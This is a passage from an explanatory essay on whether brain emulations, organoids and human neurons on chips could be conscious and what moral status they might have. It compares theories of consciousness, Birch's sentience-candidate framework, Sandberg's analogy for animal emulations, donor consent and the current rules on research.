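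Another commentator, Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, sympathises with Seth but points out that engineers could build most of the properties he lists into machines. They already make chips with continuous dynamics and robots that interact with their surroundings. A biological theory based on such properties might have to call those machines conscious. If its supporters instead keep choosing whatever properties machines still lack, the theory only reflects what engineers have not yet built. Kleiner suggests defining biological naturalism as the claim that no formal description captures what all conscious organisms share. If that claim is true, running the right program would not be enough to make Nora's copy conscious, because a program is a formal description. Kleiner offers this only as a definition and does not argue that the claim is true. A third commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*,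 says it is very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on which materials could be conscious.

Functionalists can also accept most of Seth's biology. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* notes that real and simulated regulation may perform similar functions, so the physical difference between them does not by itself show that consciousness needs the real kind. *Interfacing consciousness* adds that a detailed enough simulation could include the biological material itself. Seth would answer that simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, which is true, but he still has to explain why an experience such as a headache requires something to be kept alive.

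Part of Seth's case is compatible with functionalism. He distinguishes the claim that we can understand human experience only by considering that humans are alive from the stronger claim that experience depends on living material. The weaker claim could also be true of Nora's copy, which has her emotions because she once had a body to regulate. Saad, in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, argues that most proposed links between biology and consciousness don't settle whether AI can be conscious. The claim that would settle it is that a system must have biological states to be conscious, at least under the laws of nature.

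Seth observes that every known conscious system is alive, which he thinks makes biological naturalism no more speculative than computational functionalism. But every known conscious system also has a brain organised in a particular way. Nobody has seen that organisation in something that isn't alive, so Seth's observation fits both views equally well. He says his case is not conclusive and may be entirely wrong.

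### Biological computationalism

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru proposed a position between the two in 2025. They agree with functionalists that the brain computes, but they think it does so in a way that ordinary computers do not. They describe the idea in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026) and give biological computation three properties:

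1. It is hybrid. Separate events such as spikes occur within continuously changing voltages and chemical concentrations, and each affects the other.
2. Its scales are inseparable. No clean line divides the brain's "software" from its "hardware", so changing an ion channel changes the computation.
3. It is metabolically grounded. A limited energy supply has shaped what the brain can represent and how it learns.

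If consciousness depends on this kind of computation, Nora's emulation would probably not be conscious when run on an ordinary computer. But Milinkovic and Aru think a new kind of machine with the same three properties might be conscious, even without living cells, so they want researchers to look for the right kind of computing matter instead of the right program.

Functionalists can answer each point. A digital model can track continuous quantities with errors smaller than the brain's own noise, so the hybrid property need not affect what the copy does. The energy supply shaped the organisation of Nora's brain, and the copy inherits that organisation despite its different power supply. Inseparable scales would make the copy hard to build, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation might be infeasible without scale separation. But if a copy behaves faithfully, it evidently includes enough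 detail for behaviour, and Milinkovic and Aru would need a separate reason to think that consciousness requires more.

Some of the disagreement is about what "computation" means. Ruffini argues in *Computation & Consciousness* that the claim "consciousness is not computation" relies on an ambiguity in the word. If it covers continuous and hybrid processes, a functionalist could accept all three properties and still say that organisation is what matters.

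Seth makes a related argument using "mortal computation", the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's term for computation that cannot be separated from its hardware. Ordinary software is "immortal" because it can give the same results on a new machine, but this requires constant error correction, which uses energy. Seth infers that a brain as efficient as ours cannot be running immortal software. This is a good reason to think that Nora's brain did not work like a laptop, but it does not rule out a less efficient machine reproducing what her brain did.

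### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed integrated information theory (IIT), according to which a conscious experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects in a physical system. Integrated information measures, roughly, how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. As Seth explains the theory, consciousness exists wherever this quantity reaches a maximum. Under IIT, whether a system is conscious does not depend on what it is made of or what program it runs.

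Suppose two of Nora's neurons excite each other. In her brain, each cell physically changes the other. In the computer, two numbers in memory represent their voltages, and neither number changes the other. A processor reads one number, does a calculation, stores the result and moves on to the next pair. The computer therefore keeps its own physical pattern of causes and effects, whatever it is calculating. If IIT is correct, Nora's copy is not conscious on this machine, even if it reproduces her behaviour in every detail.

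Engineers could instead build a neuromorphic machine, with a physical circuit for each neuron and a physical connection for each of her synapses. If its parts acted on one another as her neurons did, IIT would imply that the copy was conscious, although the machine would be no more alive than the computer. IIT therefore agrees with biological naturalism that the copy on the ordinary computer would not be conscious, but because of how the computer's parts act on one another, not because the computer isn't alive.

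Chalmers's story of the tiny workers is the natural functionalist reply. Engineers could gradually turn the neuromorphic machine into the ordinary one by letting each circuit take over the work of its neighbours. The copy's reports would stay the same at every stage, even though IIT implies that its experience would change or disappear. Supporters of IIT have to accept this strange result, which is the fading problem again.

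There is also a difficulty in testing the theory. If a network's next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), its state after three steps is

x(3) = f(I₃, f(I₂, f(I₁, x(0))))

An engineer could build a separate layer of hardware for each use of f, so that signals only travel forwards. This "feedforward" network would give the same outputs as the original for those three steps. With enough layers it could match Nora for an hour, though it would be enormous. According to IIT, every feedforward network has zero consciousness, so the theory implies a difference in consciousness that no test of behaviour could detect. Its supporters can reply that behaviour is not a reliable guide to consciousness, but then they need another way to confirm their claims about machines.

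The four positions can be compared by imagining Nora's brain copied into three different media:

| Position | Ordinary computer | Neuromorphic machine | Living neurons wired like hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Probably not conscious | Probably not, unless the machine is in some sense alive | Could be conscious |
| Biological computationalism | Probably not conscious | Could be, if it has all three properties | Could be conscious |
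| Integrated information theory | Not conscious | Conscious, if its parts affect one another as hers did | Conscious |

### The value of the copy's own testimony

Nora's copy would say that it was conscious and describe its headache in detail. But as with the virtual fly's lifelike walking, the report is evidence only if it is more likely when the copy is conscious than when it is not. A faithful copy would say what Nora would have said whether or not it was conscious, so its report is almost no evidence either way. Chalmers makes a similar observation about the switch in Nora's brain. He says there is no point in doing the experiment because we already know that the person would report no change. He adds that this report would be hard to dispute, but anyone who doubts that silicon can support experience will also doubt the report of someone whose brain is partly silicon.

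The copy's testimony is still better evidence of feelings than a language model's. A language model learns from a great deal of human writing about feelings, which is enough to explain why it might claim to have them. Nora's copy talks about headaches because it contains the same processes that made Nora talk about them. Its testimony is weaker evidence if modellers filled gaps in the scan by training it to speak as she did.

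The same point may be the best argument for functionalism. Whatever made Nora say that her head hurt has a counterpart in the copy that works in the same way. If the copy feels nothing, the feature of her brain that made her headache hurt was not needed to produce anything she ever said or thought about it. A biological naturalist can accept this, since different causes can have the same effect, and a real metabolic process might have done in Nora what a calculation does in the copy. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if people described their experiences so accurately using processes that would work just as well without any experience.

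Brain research could help indirectly. Seth describes statistical measures of whether knowing a system's fine details improves predictions of its large-scale behaviour. If neural activity turned out to depend on metabolism at every scale, Cao and Godfrey-Smith would have better evidence that a copy like Nora's is impossible. It would be even more striking if a series of otherwise complete emulations spoke normally about everything except their own feelings, although a modelling error could also cause that.

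None of this would be a direct test. Experiments on people can show which brain processes accompany reports of experience, but they can't separate the brain's organisation from its biology, because a living brain always has both. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at the McGovern Institute, says that no existing theory of consciousness is complete enough for us to trust a measurement of consciousness, and that even a theory that worked for human brains might not work for machines.

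For a copy as faithful as Nora's, functionalism seems somewhat more plausible than biological naturalism, because many of the biologists' best examples cast doubt on whether anyone could make the copy, not on whether it would feel anything. This is clearest for a machine with a physical part for each neuron, and less certain for a program on an ordinary computer, where the argument also depends on counting stored numbers as real parts. People would probably have to decide how to treat the copy without knowing whether it could suffer.

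## Whether being biological changes what is owed to a brain-based system

Whether a copied brain is biological depends on what someone means by "biological" or "organic", and none of the meanings is a good substitute for asking whether the system can suffer. People may still ask whether it is biological because nobody may ever be able to test whether it feels anything. The answer might also seem to settle whether the system has moral status, which means mattering morally for its own sake, so that others have duties towards it.

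### Five systems and three senses of "organic"

A system can be organic in its material, its origin or the way it works. The table has one test for each of the first two senses and two for the third, which are whether the system's physical parts signal to each other as neurons do and whether the system maintains itself. It covers five systems, including two kinds of human emulation that nobody can build yet.

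| System | Living cells? | Comes from an organism? | Parts signal like neurons? | Maintains itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eon's virtual fly | No | Yes, from several flies | No, it calculates the signals | No |
| Human emulation on ordinary chips | No | Yes, from a scanned brain | No, it calculates the signals | No |
| The same emulation on neuromorphic (brain-like) chips | No | Yes, from a scanned brain | Yes, roughly | No |
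| Human neurons on a chip | Yes | Yes, from a donor's cells | Yes | Partly, since people have to feed it |
| Mouse with human-derived cortex | Yes | Yes, from a mouse and a donor's cells | Yes | Yes |

All five come from an organism, but only two contain living cells, and only the mouse passes every test. Two people could agree on every fact about the virtual fly and still disagree about whether it is organic.

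A single column can leave out important differences. The human emulation would have a person's wiring but none of their cells, while the neurons on a chip have a donor's genes without the donor's wiring. The last column also leaves out differences. *AI Is Dead. Organoids Are Alive* (Rowlands, 2026) quotes Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs as saying that self-repair and energy efficiency are features "you get for free in biology", but his company's cultures repair themselves only while technicians feed them.

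### Material and origin

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed two principles that would make a being's material and origin morally irrelevant in themselves. Under the first, two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of. Under the second, they have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came to exist.

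Most people already accept something like this for humans. A child conceived through IVF matters as much as any other child, and nobody loses moral status by receiving an artificial heart. The principles also allow people to have special duties to a being they created, as parents do to their children.

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* makes a more general argument from two premises. The first is that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. The second is that there could be AIs that do not differ from humans in any relevant respect. The paper concludes that such AIs would deserve similar consideration. This follows from the premises, so an opponent has to reject one of them, most plausibly the second.

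Neither argument shows that an emulation would have moral status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principles apply only to beings with the same conscious experience, and they rule out only the view that a being's pain matters less because the being is made of silicon or because somebody built it. Seth, who suspects that only living things are conscious, could accept both principles and still think that nobody can wrong a silicon copy.

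### Biology as a ground and biology as evidence

Someone who thinks that biology matters might mean that being biological gives a system moral status, which makes biology a *ground* of that status. Or they might mean that biological systems are more likely to be sentient, which makes biology *evidence*. Let B mean that a system is biological, S that it is sentient and M that it has moral status. If biology is only evidence, then

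P(S | B) > P(S | not B), but P(M | S, B) = P(M | S, not B)

Learning that a system is biological raises the probability that it is sentient, but once we know that it is sentient, what it is made of is no further evidence about its moral status. Someone who thinks being biological is itself a ground for moral status would reject the second claim.

Biological naturalists say that biology is necessary for sentience. If they are right, and moral status requires sentience, then no silicon system has moral status. Even then, biology would matter only because of its connection to sentience.

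A kidney organoid is a good test of whether being biological is enough to give something moral status. It is alive and may be entirely human. Yet Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, thinks people should celebrate research on kidney organoids and reserves his concern for neural tissue, which might one day feel something. Most people would probably agree, which suggests they do not think tissue has moral status just because it is living and human.

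Some people still give moral weight to human origin, particularly in the brain. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun calls the brain "the seat of personality and who we are" in KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026), and thinks it reasonable to be especially careful. Human origin could matter as evidence, since human brain tissue may be more likely than other tissue to produce human-like experience. Human tissue could also deserve respect, as a corpse does, though we can owe a corpse respect without thinking we could hurt it. If human origin were enough for moral status, and more important than sentience, 200,000 human neurons on a chip might matter more than a whole mouse, which is hard to believe.

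Knowing that a system is conscious would not settle how to treat it either. Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, point out that laboratories already experiment on rats, which most people consider conscious. *Consciousness and the ethics of human brain organoid research* argues that what we can know about an organoid's consciousness is not enough to determine which protections it needs. Those protections would also depend, for example, on whether the organoid could feel pain or had only faint, neutral experiences.

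### Treating a copied mouse as a mouse

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, regards the moral status of animal emulations as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy, giving each emulation the moral standing of the animal it copies. He told Gizmodo that it may be best to assume that an emulation could have the same mental processes as the original. In a passage quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he writes that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail is just as cruel. A researcher would need as good a reason to hurt the emulation as to hurt the mouse, and could give the emulation virtual painkillers.

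This proposal has the advantage of not requiring a theory of consciousness. If the emulated mouse feels nothing, researchers who take the precaution lose some time and perhaps a few experiments. If it can feel pain, ignoring that could cause a great deal of suffering, because researchers can easily run the same painful experiment thousands of times in software.

The analogy is less helpful when the copy is incomplete. Eon's fly has no hunger and cannot learn, so it is unclear how much of a fly's moral standing it should have. A faulty copy might also be worse off than the original. Gizmodo includes a warning that early conscious machines might have serious deficits and experience them, with no political lobby or representative on an ethics committee. Comparing such a copy with a healthy mouse could lead people to underestimate its suffering.

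In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a human emulation called Emma. Her makers combine brain scans from thousands of volunteers and adjust the model by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, Emma's mental state resembles dreaming or psychosis, and she needs about another million years before she can think coherently. Her makers then confine and monitor her, secretly test her in virtual situations, and change her goals to make her safe.

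Treating an ordinary person this way would be deeply wrong. Bradley and Saad think a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has moral interests, so some doubt about Emma's consciousness would not excuse her makers. They recommend delaying such systems until people have resolved the ethical problems. Their concern weakens the case for using copied people to supervise AI, because showing that a copy is trustworthy might require mistreating it. They add that people can think about emulations more fairly now, before anyone has a financial reason to ignore the emulations' interests.

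### Sentience candidates

Sandberg's analogy does not help with an organoid, which is not a copy of any animal. Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* develops a precautionary approach that covers more cases, including animals, unresponsive patients and AI. His *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) proposes asking whether a system is a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient.

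A sentience candidate is a system that at least one reasonable, evidence-based theory would count as sentient. Like most people, and unlike the DishBrain team, Birch uses "sentient" to mean capable of experiences that feel good or bad. He identifies five reasonable positions on what sentience requires in a brain:

1. Mechanisms found only in primates.
2. Mechanisms found only in the neocortex of mammals, the layered outer part of the brain.
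3. The neocortex in mammals, or something that does a similar job in other animals.
4. The midbrain and other structures below the cortex, but only in vertebrates.
5. Those structures, or something that does a similar job in other animals, such as the central complex in an insect's brain.

Birch does not think the evidence for views outside this range is strong enough to guide practical decisions. For example, it would be a mistake to judge sentience by counting neurons. The human cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the cortex only 16 billion, but people born without a cerebellum can have normal mental development despite problems with movement.

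He proposes a "brainstem rule", under which an organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it develops or connects to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. Current organoids do not meet this condition. Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026) describes "brainstem organoids" at Johns Hopkins University, but they are only about a millimetre wide, and an organoid can resemble part of a brainstem without regulating arousal.

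If researchers create a candidate, Birch suggests either a moratorium on that type of organoid or an ethical review that weighs harms against benefits, as in animal research. He also warns against regulating organoid research more strictly than animal research, because organoids could replace some animal experiments.

The mouse with a human-derived cortex is a candidate for sentience on several of the five positions. If sentience depends on the midbrain, the mouse could be sentient even without a cortex. If it depends on the neocortex, mice engineered to have almost none might lack sentience, and a transplant that worked well enough might restore it. The human cells would then matter because of what they do in the mouse's brain, not because they are human. According to KIOS, bioethicists at the 2025 Asilomar meeting wanted to discourage attempts to enhance animals' brains. The same reasoning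 could support their view, since new abilities might bring new ways to suffer.

A faithful human emulation would reproduce the relevant mechanisms in software, whichever of the five positions is correct. Many philosophers think that would be enough for sentience, so by Birch's definition the emulation would presumably be a candidate on either kind of chip. Under his approach, people can take precautions without first settling the dispute between functionalists and biological naturalists.

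### Organoids without a body

Croxford and Bayne think precautions are appropriate only if there is "reasonable suspicion" that a system is conscious, based on assumptions that experts widely share. A mere possibility is not enough, because some theories allow that plants or language models might be conscious. They argue that organoids with no senses and no way to act do not meet this standard.

One argument is that only a brain that has interacted with the world through a body has a real chance of being conscious. Consciousness, on this view, is like reading, which in practice only develops in people who have spent a long time around words. A developing brain also needs sensory input to organise itself. People born with cataracts in both eyes have permanent vision problems if surgeons remove the cataracts after age 10, whereas people who develop cataracts as adults can see normally as soon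 as surgeons remove them.

Dreaming seems to be a counterexample, since people can have vivid experiences with almost no input from their senses. Croxford and Bayne reply that the brains known to dream have a long history of embodiment. A more direct challenge comes from an experiment in which organoids produced bursts of activity similar to those in premature babies. Croxford and Bayne answer that these bursts may only prepare a brain for later thought, and that the organoids were very simple.

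They also argue that consciousness requires representations, and that something is a representation only if a system uses it as one. Seaweed on a beach might happen to spell "dragon", but it isn't a word unless someone treats it as one. An isolated organoid has active neurons, but it probably has no way to use their activity as information about anything.

People could make a similar mistake about pain. Pașca's team has connected four organoids to model the pathway that carries pain signals to the brain. The bioethicist Alta Charo told KIOS that this work sounds disturbing unless people understand that the network lacks the circuitry to feel pain.

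These are good reasons to doubt that isolated organoids are conscious, but Croxford and Bayne acknowledge that supporters of integrated information theory could deny that consciousness requires a body. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* calls it premature to dismiss concerns about organoid consciousness.

Researchers might be able to adapt a test of human consciousness for organoids. They stimulate a person's brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the response is, which tracks consciousness fairly well in people. But they calibrated the test on people, using signs such as speech and deliberate behaviour, so nobody knows what score would indicate consciousness in an organoid.

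Croxford and Bayne deliberately exclude tissue connected to sensors or computers, so their argument does not cover human neurons on a chip. The cells in DishBrain, which moved a paddle in Pong, had some interaction with an environment and arguably used representations. This removes two reasons to deny that they were conscious but gives little reason to think they were, since a self-driving car also has sensors and uses representations. The cells have no working brainstem, so they do not qualify as candidates under Birch's rule, although he does not claim that a brainstem is the only way to qualify.

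The argument from embodiment may even favour a human emulation over an organoid. The emulation would never have had a living body, but it would be a copy of a brain that had one. If a body matters because it helps to organise the brain, the emulation would already have that organisation.

### Was the virtual fly conscious?

In The Verge's March 2026 article *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, Andregg said Eon's team considered its fly "conscious in a limited sense" because "it can smell, see, taste, etc." The philosopher Tom McClelland thought biology was important to behaviour and that Eon had "at best" uploaded some of the fly's mind.

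In September, Mineault took the opposite view from Andregg, writing that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". He was responding to the later wave of virtual flies playing computer games, after a Reddit user suggested that people were torturing one. He also lists properties of neurons and synapses that a connectome leaves out.

Andregg's reason is weak, because the virtual fly could detect sugar without experiencing it, just as a smoke alarm detects smoke. His claim about sight is weaker still, because the visual activity did not substantially influence the fly's behavior. In its technical account, Eon Systems was more cautious than its chief executive and called the fly "very much a work-in-progress".

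Mineault is probably right, but his list of missing details does not prove it, because nobody knows which details consciousness requires. For the virtual fly to be sentient, insects would have to be capable of sentience, a computer model would have to be able to preserve it, and this model would have to include enough of the fly. If each condition had an independent one-in-three chance, the overall probability would be just under 4%. One in three seems far too high for the last condition, given how much the model omits. People need not worry much about the existing fly, but the probability could rise as models add hunger, learning and responses to injury.

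### What current rules cover

British and European Union laws on animal experiments protect living vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses. They cover the mouse with a human-derived cortex because mice are vertebrates. In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act excludes mice bred for research, but federal health agencies require a committee to review the vertebrate experiments they fund. A privately funded laboratory might therefore have less oversight.

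None of these laws covers the virtual fly or either human emulation. Sandberg's analogy would change little for the fly, since even the strictest laboratory standards place few restrictions on invertebrate research, according to an article carried by MacSurfer. It would make a large difference for an emulated rat, because regulators take harm to real rats seriously. American federal rules on human research define a human subject as a living individual, so they would probably not protect an emulation of someone who had died.

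Human neurons on a chip also fall outside animal research law. The International Society for Stem Cell Research's voluntary 2021 guidelines exempt most research on organoids in dishes from specialised ethical review because there was no evidence that organoids could be conscious or feel pain. They leave the review of transplants into animals after birth to animal research committees, with help from relevant specialists. Stem cell guidelines do not apply to software, even if it copies a human brain.

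The most immediate protections for neurons on a chip concern the person who donated the cells. Researchers argued in *Nature* in July 2026 that many donors do not know their cells could end up in a computer, according to Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate*. Many donors give broad consent, which allows future biomedical research without naming each project. Someone who donated to help cancer patients might not expect a company to use their neurons for computing. Some donors are particularly worried about commercial work with brain organoids.

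Exame's *Células cerebrais humanas podem virar computadores* (2026) describes a precedent that the researchers cite. Members of the Havasupai tribe in the United States gave blood for diabetes research in the 1990s, then learned years later that scientists had also used it to study mental illness and the tribe's ancestry. Their objections led to a legal dispute. Their complaint was reasonable even though nobody thinks the blood samples could suffer. The human origin of tissue can therefore create duties to the donor without giving the tissue moral status.

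The researchers writing in *Nature* prefer that laboratories create new stem cell lines from donors who explicitly agree to computing uses. If that is impossible, laboratories should ask existing donors for new consent. An independent ethics committee should decide only if neither option is feasible, as may often happen with old samples whose donors nobody can trace.

There is less agreement about who should oversee the tissue itself. The report of the 2025 Asilomar Conference says that current oversight systems are not equipped for the questions raised by organoids, transplants and biocomputing. Hank Greely, the Stanford law professor who organised the meeting with Pașca, said most participants seemed to want something to look at the field but did not agree on what "looking at" meant, according to Undark. In October 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced an alliance to write best-practice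 guidance for organoid research in Britain.

Consent would be even more complicated for a human emulation. A person could agree to have their brain scanned after death, but the copy would live with the result. It might remember agreeing and still want the experiment to stop. No current rule on donated tissue or animal research would give it the right to refuse.
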